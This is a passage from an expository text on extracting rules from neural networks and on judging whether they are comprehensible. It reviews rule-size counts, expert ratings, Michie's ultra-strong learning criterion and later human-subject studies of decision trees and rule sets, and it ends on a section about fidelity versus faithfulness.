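Craven mentions one algorithm, T2, that is guaranteed to find the best tree with two levels of single-feature tests. A version for *d* levels takes time proportional to *n*ᵈ*m*ᵈ⁻¹ log *m* for *n* features and *m* cases. With 57 features and 10,000 cases, each additional level multiplies the work by 570,000. Trepan has no such guarantee, so when one of its small trees has low fidelity, it is unclear whether a better tree of that size exists.

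### What the counts leave out

Pedro Domingos argued in 1999 that people confuse two reasons for preferring simple models. The first, which he disputed, is that they predict new cases better. The second is that they are easier to understand. He accepted the second reason but warned that simplicity and comprehensibility are not the same. In 2014, Alex Freitas objected more specifically to judging comprehensibility by size. He pointed out that size measures only the form of a model and ignores what its conditions mean, and that a user may distrust a model because it seems too simple for the problem.

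A typical heart-disease tree in the appendix to Craven's thesis starts with a 4-of-10 test and classifies patients who pass it as healthy. One of the ten conditions is a fasting blood sugar above 120 mg/dl. Doctors regard high blood sugar as a risk factor for heart disease, so this condition points in the wrong direction. It might reflect an accident of the data or a real pattern among these patients, but either way a doctor is likely to question it. Reversing the condition would not change either of Craven's counts. Freitas recommended building models that respect known directions of effect, because users are more willing to accept them.

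In the protein-coding tree, the 13 conditions of the first test include the absence of the words TAG, TAA and TGA. A biologist would recognize these as the three stop codons, which mark the end of a protein, and could read the three conditions as one, "no stop codon". Other readers would see unrelated strings of letters. The biologist might also find the test strange, because it requires only 11 of the 13 conditions. A sequence that contains a stop codon can therefore pass, although one would expect a stop codon to count for much more than the other words.

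Which tree is easier to understand also depends on the reader's task. Someone who wants to know why a network classified one sequence as it did needs to follow only one path through the tree. If a C4.5 tree with 153 nodes were evenly balanced, that path would contain seven or eight single-feature tests. The two-node Trepan tree requires checking up to 13 conditions at its root and, for many sequences, another 28 after that. Real C4.5 trees are seldom balanced, so some of their paths are longer. Still, the C4.5 tree could well be quicker to use for a single case, even with more than 70 times as many nodes, while the Trepan tree gives a better overview of the whole network.

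Counting is still useful because it is quick and anyone who counts the same rule set in the same way will get the same result. A program can count the rules in every set from Towell and Shavlik's repeated cross-validation in seconds, whereas no biologist would have read them all. Towell and Shavlik used size as a first check, then examined the meaning of individual rules in sets small enough to be potentially readable. A set of 322 rules fails such a check under almost any view of comprehensibility.

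Size is also convincing evidence that one description is easier to understand when it is much smaller on every measure. In the exchange-rate study, Trepan's tree had five nodes and 14 references, while the smallest of the four trees that Craven learned directly from the data had 53 nodes and 53 references. Trepan's tree was also at least as accurate on the test days as any of those four.

Counts are most reliable for comparing two versions of the same function in the same notation. While building a test, Trepan may arrive at "two of {x1, x2, x3, not x3}". Exactly one of the last two conditions always holds, so Trepan replaces the test with "one of {x1, x2}", which gives the same result in every case. The remaining conditions mean the same as before, and the reader has two fewer to check.

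## How often were extracted rules tested on people?

Researchers who extracted rules from neural networks in the 1990s almost never asked anyone else to read the rules. Towell and Shavlik read their own rules and reported what they found, while Craven measured his trees and printed examples. The clearest exception, a 1997 study with two neurologists, used rules that a program had learned from patient records rather than from a network.

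### Researchers reading their own rules

To judge whether individual rules were meaningful, Towell and Shavlik trained a network on all 106 promoter examples, extracted rules from it with MofN and SUBSET, and read them. They restricted SUBSET's search to get a set short enough to print. That set misclassified about a quarter of the examples, so the SUBSET rules they read were much less accurate than the ones they had scored.

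They called the MofN rules "somewhat murky", though far easier to understand than a network with 3,000 links. One of these rules concerns the minus-35 region, a site about 35 letters before the start of the gene where a protein attaches to the DNA. To apply it, a reader has to:

1. count how many of five positions match the letters TTGAT, and multiply the count by 4.0
2. add 1.5 for each match with a second pattern
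3. subtract 1.5 for each match with a third pattern
4. answer "yes" if the total is greater than 10

Three matches with TTGAT give 12, which is enough unless the other two positions both match the third pattern. The rule set has four such rules for this region and four for another.

Towell and Shavlik pointed out that biologists already used something very similar to these rules, the weight matrix, a table that gives each letter a score at each position. This similarity partly meets Michalski's demand for descriptions that an expert might have produced. But Towell and Shavlik did not report any biologist's opinion of the rules in either form.

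Towell and Shavlik's best evidence that a person could learn from the rules is a finding about promoters. The rules they had taken from the biological literature required the right letters in two contact regions and a suitable "conformation", meaning letters elsewhere that give the DNA helix the right twist. The extracted rules no longer included the conformation requirement. EITHER dropped it too, and LINUS seldom used it. They concluded that letters outside the two regions matter less than the conformation hypothesis suggests.

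So at least two people learned something from an extracted rule set. But they had designed the algorithm and knew the original rules well. It is also much easier to notice that a whole condition is missing than to work out which sequences a weighted sum accepts.

How easily people can understand these rules also depends on the labels. The name "minus-35" comes from the biologists' rules, and MofN attaches it to a hidden unit, assuming that training has not changed what the unit stands for. Towell and Shavlik found that units usually kept their meanings, but warned that a large shift could make the rules hard to understand, and wanted the system to flag such cases. A reader who trusted an outdated label would misread the rule. Asking biologists to explain the rule might reveal the mistake, but counting antecedents or measuring fidelity would not.

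Towell and Shavlik themselves judged how comprehensible the rules from their MofN method were. Their paper's abstract lists "human comprehensible" rules among the four major results of their empirical tests. In the body, they judge the rule sets small enough for experts in the field to understand, but near the end they admit that they are "not completely satisfied" with how comprehensible the rules are.

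Craven defined comprehensibility as how easily people can inspect and understand a model. His abstract calls Trepan's trees comprehensible, but none of the 21 tables in his thesis reports how well readers understood a tree or what they thought of one. Readers can judge for themselves from an appendix, which prints a representative tree for each of seven of his problems.

### Two neurologists and 32 decision lists

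Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997), in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, objected that most work on understandable rules equated comprehensibility with size, and gave Craven's thesis as an example. They suspected that experts care more about whether rules agree with what they already know than about size.

The task was to detect early dementia from patients' answers to two standard questionnaires. Doctors normally add up the errors and compare the total with a threshold. Programs that learned from the individual answers were more accurate, but their rules made little sense to a neurologist. One rule classified patients as normal if they had more than five years of education and knew neither the date nor the name of a nearby street.

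Pazzani and colleagues explain how a program comes to learn such a rule. As the program adds conditions, it has fewer cases left to learn from, as a tree learner does, so a chance pattern in the data can look informative towards the end of a rule. Several conditions may also be about equally informative, and the program picks one without regard to whether it makes medical sense.

To remedy this, they added monotonicity constraints. For each feature, the user states which direction points towards impairment, and the rule learner, FOCL, considers only conditions that agree. The researchers divided the data 50 times into 210 training patients and 105 test patients. FOCL was 90.7% accurate with the constraints and 90.6% accurate without them. Its unconstrained rules contained 4.65 conditions on average, of which 2.13 violated the constraints, while its constrained rules contained 4.30. Accuracy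 fell to 88.1% when the researchers reversed every constraint, so the experts' expectations were somewhat informative about the patients.

To find out whether the constraints mattered to doctors, the researchers drew 16 random samples of 200 patients and had FOCL learn two decision lists from each, one with constraints and one without. A decision list is a series of rules, tried in order until one applies. The researchers printed each of the 32 lists on its own sheet, shuffled the sheets, and asked two neurologists to rate each list from 0 to 10 for how willing they would be to follow it when screening patients.

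| | Neurologist 1 | Neurologist 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, unconstrained lists | 3.25 | 0.25 |
| Average rating, constrained lists | 5.56 | 2.38 |
| Correlation of rating with wrong-way conditions | 0.433 | 0.623 |
| Correlation of rating with number of conditions | 0.208 | 0.020 |
| Correlation of rating with number of rules | 0.278 | 0.011 |

The correlations give only the strength of each relationship, but both neurologists rated the constrained lists significantly higher. Neurologist 1 had worked with the project for about a year and knew that it aimed to produce comprehensible rules. Neurologist 2 had no connection with the project and did not know its aim, so the second column is the better evidence.

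Pazzani and colleagues concluded that size also affected Neurologist 1's ratings, though less than the wrong-way conditions did. But with 32 lists, a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be significant at the 5% level, and neither of Neurologist 1's size correlations does. Size had little chance to affect the ratings, however, because FOCL had kept all the lists short and the average sizes of the two groups differed by less than 10%. The result doesn't mean that a neurologist would accept a list of 300 rules as readily as a list of three.

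The neurologists' ratings also measure acceptance rather than understanding. A doctor can understand a rule and still refuse to follow it because it treats not knowing the date as a sign of health. Acceptance was low even for the better lists, which Neurologist 2 gave an average of 2.38 out of 10. One possible reason can be seen in a constrained list printed in the paper. Its last rule classifies anyone with more than 17 years of education as normal, whatever their answers to the questionnaires. The constraints permit this because they govern only the direction of a condition.

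Pazzani and colleagues called their evidence preliminary. Their later paper, *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2001), added a second data set, on the risk of intellectual disability. The constrained rules were again at least as accurate as the others, and experts were on average more willing to use them.

In both papers a rule learner produced the rules directly from data. The researchers had also tried neural networks on the dementia data, but found no method substantially more accurate than the others, so they had little reason to extract rules from a network. With extracted rules, the constraints could lower fidelity, which was not a concern here. If a network treats a wrong answer as a sign of health, a rule with that condition describes the network faithfully, and removing the condition makes the rule less faithful. The blood-sugar condition in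 Craven's heart-disease tree may be such a case.

### Michie's criterion

In 1988 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, proposed a way to test whether people understand what a machine has learned. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes his three grades of machine learning. A weak learner improves its predictions by learning from data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner also teaches what it has learned to people, who then perform better than they would by studying the data alone.

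In these terms, a trained network is a weak learner, and extracting rules from it produces the symbols that a strong learner needs. The rules qualify as ultra-strong only if they improve the performance of the people who study them.

*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) states the last requirement formally. Let *D* be the function to learn and *E* a set of examples of it. One group of people studies the examples briefly, and a second group studies *M*(*E*), the output of a machine that has learned from those examples. Both groups then answer new cases without looking back at the material. If τ_h is the average score of the first group and τ_ex that of the second, the effect of the machine's explanation is

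*E*_ex = τ_ex − τ_h.

A machine counts as ultra-strong only if this difference is positive and statistically convincing. Such a test of the promoter rules would have one group of biologists study the training sequences and another study MofN's rules, then have both groups classify new sequences from memory.

The test is stricter than everyday use in one respect, because people have to remember the rules, while a doctor could read them from a printed copy. People score points for correct answers, so the test suits someone who wants accurate rules or new knowledge about promoters. For someone who wants to understand a network, *D* can be the network's own answers instead. People then score a point for predicting what the network does, including its mistakes. The comparison group sees the network's answers to a sample of cases, and *E*_ex measures how much the rules add to seeing those answers.

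### A criterion without a test

According to *Ultra-strong machine learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018), the field passed over Michie's proposal because comprehensibility, unlike accuracy, was not easy to measure. The definitions of machine learning that became standard in the 1990s, such as Tom Mitchell's of 1997, therefore mentioned only performance.

Researchers were still interested in comprehensibility, and the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence held a workshop on it in Montreal in 1995. But this interest did not lead to a shared way of testing readable models on readers. In *Rule Extraction: Where Do We Go from Here?* (1999), Craven and Shavlik wrote that after nearly a decade of active research, rule extraction had not had the impact it should have had. They thought it could still have a large impact if researchers worked on several commonly overlooked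 issues, because the need for readable descriptions of complex models was greater than ever.

About ten years later, Diederich and Tickle, two of the three researchers who had proposed the 1995 criteria, wrote *Quo vadis?* with Geva. They observed that data-mining software still generally did not include rule extraction from networks, and listed the lack of evaluation techniques and larger benchmark data sets among the obstacles. They also described a newer view of extraction as an interactive process involving the user. Under this approach, someone would at least read the rules while they could still be changed.

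The lack of user studies is probably not the only reason for this slow adoption. Extracted trees were often only a little more accurate than trees learned directly from data, which companies could get from standard software. But a developer trying to persuade a hospital to use extracted rules had no evidence that its doctors would understand them.

Muggleton and colleagues were the first to test Michie's criterion, thirty years after he proposed it. They used Metagol, a program that learns definitions in the form of logic programs. Participants could not reliably work out a relational concept from the examples alone, but they could apply Metagol's definition to new cases. In a separate experiment, comprehension depended on how complex a program was and on whether it contained predicates that the learning program had invented and that had no meaningful name.

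That second result is also relevant to extracted rules, because a hidden unit in an ordinary network has no name. Saito and Nakano therefore wrote rules that led directly from inputs to outputs, and ended up with hundreds of them. A method that keeps the hidden units produces a shorter rule set, but its readers have to interpret conditions such as "hidden unit 7 is on". The shorter set scores better on the usual counts, which don't take the missing names into account.

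Explicit rules can also do harm. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai and colleagues (2020) used machine-learned theories to help teach people simple two-person games. Theories within certain limits on what people can take in, which the researchers call a cognitive window, led to significantly better play than learning without help, while theories outside those limits led to significantly worse play. An extraction method guarantees only that its output is symbolic, so on this evidence it can't guarantee that a reader will be better off with the rules than without them.

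### Counting the user studies

Later research on explaining models is more extensive and uses better tools, but still rarely includes tests on people. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) worked with a professional librarian to find 18,254 papers containing keywords related to explainability and interpretability. Only 253 used terms that suggested people had taken part in an evaluation, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of all the papers found, reported some form of human study.

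Nauta and colleagues (2023) found a much higher share of papers with user tests in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*. They reviewed more than 300 papers that introduced an explanation method at major conferences over seven years. One in five evaluated the method with users, and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few examples that looked sensible.

The two counts differ mainly in which papers they include. Nauta and colleagues considered only papers with a new method to evaluate. A keyword search also finds surveys, theoretical work and papers that apply an existing method, many of which have no reason to run a user study. The search can also miss user studies if a paper describes its participants in words that are not on the keyword list.

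The search probably missed some human studies, and papers at the major conferences probably also test on users more often than others do. If one in five papers with a new method tested it on users, regardless of venue, and all 128 human studies belonged to such papers, then only 640 of the 18,254 papers, or 3.5%, would propose a new method. That seems too few for a field in which proposing methods is common. The true share of method papers that test on users may be well above 1%, but even by the higher count, four in five have no evaluation by users.

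Readers can also learn little from either figure about the quality of the studies. Suh and colleagues counted any form of human study, so a survey of two neurologists would count the same as an experiment with hundreds of participants.

### Why readers are expensive

Towell and Shavlik's repeated cross-validation produced 100 rule sets per method for each problem. A biologist who spent ten minutes on each rule set would need more than 33 hours to compare two methods on one problem, and the result would reflect only one person's opinion.

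Suitable readers are also hard to find. Pazzani and colleagues surveyed two neurologists, one of whom already belonged to the project. In slides on their 2018 work, Muggleton and colleagues cite Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, as making comprehensibility testable. It can quickly supply hundreds of participants for a task that anyone can learn, but it is poorly suited to recruiting specialists such as molecular biologists.

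Researchers also haven't agreed on which task to give people who read the rules. The neurologists rated how willing they were to follow a rule, while participants in a test of Michie's kind classify new cases. An engineer validating a network would need to find the cases it gets wrong. A rule set could do well on one task and badly on another, so results from different studies are hard to compare. Fidelity and accuracy avoid this problem because two researchers with the same rules, network and test cases will calculate the same scores.

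### The case for a substitute

*Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes three levels of evaluation and sets out when researchers may evaluate explanations without human participants. In application-grounded evaluation, experts use the explanation in their real work. In human-grounded evaluation, ordinary participants do a simplified task. Functionally grounded evaluation involves no participants and uses a formal property of the model, such as the depth of a decision tree, as a proxy.

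They consider a proxy most appropriate when experiments with people have already validated the kind of model being evaluated. A proxy can also be reasonable while a method is still immature, or when an experiment on people would be unethical.

Counting rules and antecedents is functionally grounded evaluation in this sense. Towell and Shavlik could easily defend it in 1993 because MofN was new, and there was little point in recruiting biologists before knowing whether its rules were accurate or matched the network. That defence was weaker by 1999, after nearly a decade of research. Researchers also could not cite earlier experiments as validation, because nobody in the psychological studies behind the counts had to read a decision tree.

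The neurologists' ratings offer some support for a different proxy, the number of conditions that point the wrong way. Once an expert has stated which way each feature should point, a program can count these conditions as easily as it counts antecedents. On the dementia lists, this count was more closely related to both neurologists' ratings than either measure of size was. The expert has to state the directions only once for each problem, however many rule sets the researchers compare.

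## What do experiments with people show about rule size?

Researchers in the 1990s assumed that smaller rule sets are easier to understand. Since about 2011, researchers have tested this assumption by giving people rules and trees of different sizes. The results seem to conflict, partly because the researchers measured different things. "Comprehensible" might mean that people can use the rules quickly, predict their output correctly, notice their mistakes, or say they prefer them. Smaller size usually makes people faster, but its effect on the other three outcomes is less consistent.

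### How long readers take

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, gave 69 people questions about trees that sort animals into classes such as mammals and insects. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves. The participants were 41 informatics students, 20 data-mining experts and 8 other computing specialists, and 52 of them finished all 98 questions. For most questions, the researchers recorded how long the answer took and whether it was right, and asked participants how difficult the question was.

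One study varied the size of a decision tree separately from question depth, the number of tests between the root and the deepest leaf needed for the answer. When people classified an animal, greater question depth made them significantly slower in 13 of 18 comparisons between otherwise matched questions, and made the question seem significantly harder in 16 of 18. Extra leaves also slowed people down, but only when the question was not trivial, and the statistical evidence for this effect was weaker.

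Each path through a tree is a rule, so the depth of a leaf is the number of antecedents in its rule. For someone classifying a single case, the length of the rule that applies therefore matters more than the number of rules. Piltaver and colleagues proposed a measure that takes this into account, the sum of the leaves' depths with a weight for each leaf. If the weight is the share of cases that reach the leaf, the measure gives the average number of tests per case:

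average tests per case = Σ (share of cases reaching the leaf × depth of the leaf)

Suppose a tree has four leaves at depths 1, 2, 3 and 3. If 70% of patients reach the first leaf, 20% the second and 10% the last two, a doctor carries out 0.7 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.4 tests per patient on average. If 10% reach the first leaf, 20% the second and 70% the last two, the average is 2.6. The tree has three internal nodes in both cases, so Craven's counts would not distinguish them.

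Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, timed people as they used rules of different sizes. The small sets of independent rules described the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. The researchers recruited 900 people through Mechanical Turk and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not appear to get distracted. Participants worked out what the rules would recommend, checked a given recommendation, or decided whether changing one symptom or setting would make a recommendation right or wrong. The table shows how much longer correct answers took with each addition to the rules.

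| Addition | Medical version | Food version |
|---|---|---|
| One more rule | 1.2 s | 1.0 s |
| One more item in the "then" part | 2.4 s | 1.6 s |
| One more new concept | 6.0 s | 5.9 s |
| One more repetition of a relevant condition | 1.9 s | 0.9 s |

New concepts had a significant effect in both versions, while repetitions had no significant effect in either. The two measures of size had a significant effect in only one version. The paper's text identifies this as the food version, but the figures in its table suggest it was the medical one. Going from two rules to ten added eight or nine seconds, while going from one new concept to five added about 24 seconds.

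Lage and colleagues tested the effect of new concepts, meaning combinations of conditions that can recur in several rules. They either defined a combination once under a name or wrote it out wherever it was needed. People were about 13 seconds faster in the medical version and 8 seconds faster in the food version when the combination was written out, though the researchers had expected names to help. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems* (2018) reports a similar advantage of 12 to 15 seconds from an earlier round of six experiments.

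This is relevant to extracted rules that keep a network's hidden units, because the reader has to look up what each unit stands for. However, the names in these experiments were new to everyone, whereas a biologist already knows what the minus-35 region is. Lage and colleagues wanted to test whether familiar concepts would reverse the result.

The experimenters lengthened the "then" part of the rules and not the "if" part, because readers could quickly scan the "if" part for the conditions that mattered. The results therefore don't show how an extra antecedent (a condition in the "if" part) affects readers, although antecedents are what researchers counted in the 1990s. Scanning is also less helpful with an M-of-N rule, because the reader has to count how many conditions hold.

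### Whether readers predict the output correctly

A few extra seconds may not matter if people still get the right answer. Lage and colleagues found no significant effect of any kind of complexity on correctness. Piltaver and colleagues found that correctness tended to fall with question depth in every task except classification, but the decline was not statistically significant.

Neither experiment was well suited to detecting such an effect. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, and had already removed everyone who failed the practice questions. In Piltaver and colleagues' classification task, 97.6% of the answers were right. With 69 people answering each question, there were fewer than two mistakes per question on average, so an effect of size would have been hard to see.

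The kind of question made a much clearer difference. In Piltaver and colleagues' survey, people answered correctly 96.0% of the time when they checked whether a statement was consistent with a tree, and 87.7% when they worked out what would have to change for an animal to get a different class. This fell to 72.8% when they looked for an unusual property within a class, such as being flightless among birds. In Lage and colleagues' experiments on size, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer a question about changing one symptom or setting than to predict the recommendation, a bigger increase than eight extra rules caused. Their odds of answering correctly were also lower by at least three-quarters.

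Piltaver and colleagues also found that people were slower and made more mistakes when they checked a statement containing a negation, and that this effect was larger than the effects of tree depth, number of leaves or branching. This supports Towell and Shavlik's practice of counting negated antecedents separately, but only indirectly, because the negation was in the statement and not in the tree.

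An earlier experiment did find that larger models led to more mistakes. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared several ways of presenting the same kind of classifier. Business students who had never used any of these formats classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) reports that answers became slower, less accurate and less confident as the models became more complex, though this relationship was weaker in parts of the study.

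The participants and tasks may explain the difference from the later results. Beginners make more mistakes, so size can have a larger effect on their error rate, and judging whether two models are equivalent requires reading both in full. But the experiments differ in so many other ways that this is only a guess.

Muggleton and colleagues made a larger change in length in the first of their two experiments. They gave definitions of four family relationships to 78 cognitive science students who had some training in the logic-programming language Prolog. The researchers labelled each relationship "p", and the students answered seven questions about it, such as whether it held between two particular people. Defining "great-grandparent" through "father" and "mother" alone takes eight rules with 24 conditions. Defining "parent" first reduces this to three rules with five conditions in total.

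Despite this reduction, the evidence that the shorter version helped is weak. Muggleton and colleagues report an increase of about 1.6 points out of 7 only for students who saw meaningless names in place of "father" and "mother" and who had to name the relationship after answering the questions. The increase was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.09).

The meaning of the rules seems to have mattered more than their length. "Ancestor" takes only four rules, yet the average score was 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.2 for "great-grandparent". (These averages are calculated from the published scores and combine the long and short versions.) An ancestor is a parent or a parent of an ancestor, and a definition that refers to itself is hard to follow. "Ancestor" also always came last, so tiredness may account for part of the difference. On each of the four relationships, students who recognised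 what "p" stood for scored 1.0 to 2.7 points more than those who named it wrongly. Recognising the concept may have helped them answer, or they may have both recognised it and scored higher because they understood the rules better.

The clearest effect of size on prediction comes from a study of a formula rather than a rule set. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people on Mechanical Turk. In the first, 1,250 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments, most with the help of a model that multiplied each feature by a weight and added up the results. The model used either two or eight features, and participants either saw the weights or did not. Everyone with a model saw the same predictions for the same apartments, so only the model's presentation varied.

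Before seeing each prediction, participants guessed what it would be. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model came closest, and the difference from the other groups was about 12 times its standard error. Those who saw all the weights of the eight-feature model did worst, even worse than people who saw no weights. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same pattern. So seeing how the model worked helped people predict its output when the model was small, but did not help when it was larger and may have confused them. The researchers had not planned the analysis that showed the poor result for the eight-feature model, but the result appeared in both experiments, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

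### The form of the rules

A decision table lists combinations of conditions so that each case matches exactly one entry. Muggleton and colleagues report that the students in Huysmans and colleagues' experiment were faster, more accurate and more confident with decision tables than with the other formats, and afterwards voted tables the easiest to use.

Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) compared decision lists, whose rules are ordered, with decision sets, whose rules are not. A reader can read each rule in a set by itself, but has to take the first six rules in a list into account to know what the seventh covers. Participants were faster and more accurate with sets when asked which class a model would put cases in. When they had to describe a class in their own words, they were three times as accurate with a set as with a list, and their descriptions were shorter.

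The 1990s counts don't capture this difference, because a list and a set can contain the same number of rules and antecedents. An extraction method that returns an ordered list may look concise only because each rule implicitly depends on those before it.

### Whether readers notice mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people notice a model's mistakes by including an imaginary apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model valued each bathroom highly and ignored the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. A participant who noticed the problem should have given a much lower estimate than the model's.

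In each of the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected the price less than people who could not. The number of features made no strong difference. The researchers suspected that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the odd combination of rooms.

In their third experiment, 999 participants estimated every price before they saw the model, then revised their estimates. Showing the weights no longer made them worse at correcting the mistake. In the fourth experiment, 800 people used the two-feature model, and half of them saw a warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Without the warning, people who saw the weights again corrected the price less than those who did not. With it, both groups corrected more, and the difference between them was no longer significant. For the stranger of two unusual apartments, people who saw the weights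 still corrected less (p = 0.10), so the warning may have reduced the problem without removing it.

These results concern people who use a model one case at a time. People who study the model itself are in a different position. The researchers chose the apartment with three bathrooms because they could see from the weights that the model would overprice it, and they point out that this would have been harder with an opaque model. Readable rules may therefore help an engineer find weaknesses before a model goes into use, without helping the person who later applies it.

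The experiments also measured how closely people followed the model on ordinary apartments, where following it would have made their estimates more accurate. People followed the simplest visible model no more closely than the eight-feature model with hidden weights, although in the first experiment they said they had more confidence in the simple one, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The researchers had planned that experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so they could easily have missed a smaller one.

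### Which rules readers prefer

People usually choose the smaller tree when asked which of two is easier to understand. Piltaver and colleagues showed 52 participants pairs of trees and asked how much more comprehensible one was than the other, on a scale where 0 meant no difference and 3 meant "much more".

| Preferred tree | Compared with | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn as a coloured diagram | Plain text | 2.31 |
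| 4 leaves | 10 leaves | 1.92 |
| Meaningful names | Meaningless names | 1.54 |
| Orderly layout | Random layout | 0.56 |

More than 90% of participants preferred a tree with four leaves to one with ten. When participants rated 11 trees one at a time, the average rating had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves, so the counts used in the 1990s predicted these ratings very well. But the trees had at most ten leaves, and on average participants rated none of them difficult. Drawing the tree properly mattered more than removing six leaves, and good names mattered nearly as much.

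Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) asked students to compare trees and rule sets learned from two data sets, one on labour agreements and one on contact lenses. Piltaver and colleagues report that there were 50 students, while Fürnkranz and colleagues report 100. The students generally found trees more understandable than rules. They preferred smaller models for contact lenses but larger ones for labour agreements, which they were expected to know more about. Allahyari and Lavesson suggested that people who know a subject may find the extra steps informative.

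With only two data sets, familiarity is hard to separate from the other differences between them. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because Piltaver and colleagues' participants all knew about animals and still preferred the smaller tree. But they were probably judging how much work a tree took, because by then they had spent about half an hour answering timed questions, and the rating scale asked how easily they could use, remember and explain a tree.

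The preference for short rules disappears when people are asked which rule is more convincing. Fürnkranz and colleagues showed people on a crowdsourcing site pairs of rules that differed in length but covered a similar number of cases and were about equally reliable. One pair compared a rule with a single condition about a mushroom's smell to a rule with four conditions about its gills, stalk, ring and spores. The participants gave 1,002 judgments of which rule was more plausible. In the table, a positive correlation means they tended to favour the longer rule. In the last column, participants first had to pass a check that they understood "and".

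| Subject of the rules | Pairs | Correlation | Correlation after the "and" check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 10 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Quality of life in cities | 36 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Traffic accidents | 80 | 0.05 | not reported |
| Films | 32 | −0.01 | not reported |

Shorter rules had no advantage on any of the four subjects. People may have preferred longer rules partly because they misread "and". "Friends and colleagues" usually means everyone in either group, so some people may have thought that adding a condition made a rule cover more cases. After the check, the preference disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms. The check also changed who took part, since the share of people failing the entry quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Some of the change in the correlations may therefore be due to more careful readers.

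Every count of antecedents assumes that readers know that all the conditions in a list must hold, but those failure rates suggest that many of these readers did not.

Fürnkranz and colleagues then told another group how many films each rule covered and what share of them it classified correctly. Preferences correlated with the share classified correctly (0.24) but not with the number of films covered (−0.08). People shown similar figures for extracted rules might therefore put too much trust in a rule that covers only three patients and classifies all three correctly.

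### What would carry over to a doctor or a biologist

The rules in these experiments were small, and most did not come from a neural network. Lage and colleagues wrote theirs by hand and never used more than ten. Piltaver and colleagues learned most of their trees directly from the animal data and built the smallest ones themselves. Fürnkranz and colleagues used ordinary rule learners.

A tree that tests one feature at a time should be about equally hard to follow whether or not it was extracted from a network. Trepan's trees for heart disease have about 11 internal nodes, and so about 12 leaves, which makes them only slightly larger than the largest trees that Piltaver and colleagues tested. But Trepan's trees use M-of-N tests, which nobody had to evaluate in these experiments, and MofN's weighted rules also require arithmetic. The experiments provide even less evidence about very large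 rule sets. At one second per rule, reading SUBSET's 322 promoter rules would take more than five minutes for each DNA sequence, but that estimate is extrapolated from sets of two to ten rules.

The effect of depth on speed is the result most likely to hold for doctors, because they too have to check each condition on the path. A clinical decision tree should therefore settle the most common cases near the root, even if this makes the tree slightly larger. Urgent cases could also go there, since Piltaver and colleagues' measure can give more weight to leaves whose class is important.

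Results on noticing mistakes are harder to transfer to doctors. A doctor knows much more about patients than most people know about New York apartments, and might catch errors the participants missed. But a doctor reading a screen full of rule conditions may also overlook something unusual about the patient, just as the participants overlooked the bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgment before showing them the model's, which would be easy to try with doctors.

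Preferences are the least likely to transfer, because they depend on what the reader already believes. The neurologists who rated decision lists cared more about conditions whose direction contradicted their expectations than about length. Fürnkranz and colleagues also cite a 1993 study by Kononenko in which medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules because they were too short, and preferred an explanation that listed the weight of every attribute. Shortening rules to make them easier to follow could therefore make them less acceptable to doctors.

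In *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, Cohen Arbiv, Lovat and colleagues studied a task closer to medical practice. They used decision trees to train people to identify cases of suspected cancer that need further tests, and looked for the subset of rules that would teach the most without overloading the learner. People's comprehension was related to the characteristics of the tree. In this setting, leaving out rules reduces the load on learners, but they can't apply rules they never see.

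A biologist looking for new knowledge has a task more like the one in Piltaver and colleagues' survey where people had to find an unusual property, which means reading most of the tree. The number of leaves mattered more in that task than in the others, so a small rule set probably helps the biologist more than it helps a doctor following one path. Experience with data mining also mattered, with experts right 89% of the time and students 64%, although everyone knew enough about animals to answer. A biologist may know far more about promoters than any data miner and still read a tree like a student, so some practice in reading trees might help as much as a smaller tree.

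## Does agreement with a model's outputs make an explanation faithful?

An explanation is faithful to a model if it reflects how the model reached its output. Fidelity measures only whether the outputs match, so rules can agree with a network on every test case and still misdescribe how it works.

### Two features that always coincide

Suppose a hospital uses a network to choose patients for a heart scan, and the network answers "yes" whenever a patient has been diagnosed with high blood pressure. At this hospital, every patient with the diagnosis takes blood-pressure tablets, and nobody else does. An extraction method returns the single rule "if the patient takes blood-pressure tablets, then yes."

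| Diagnosis | Tablets | Share of test patients | Network | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 30% | yes | yes |
| no | no | 70% | no | no |
| yes | no | 0% | yes | no |
| no | yes | 0% | no | yes |

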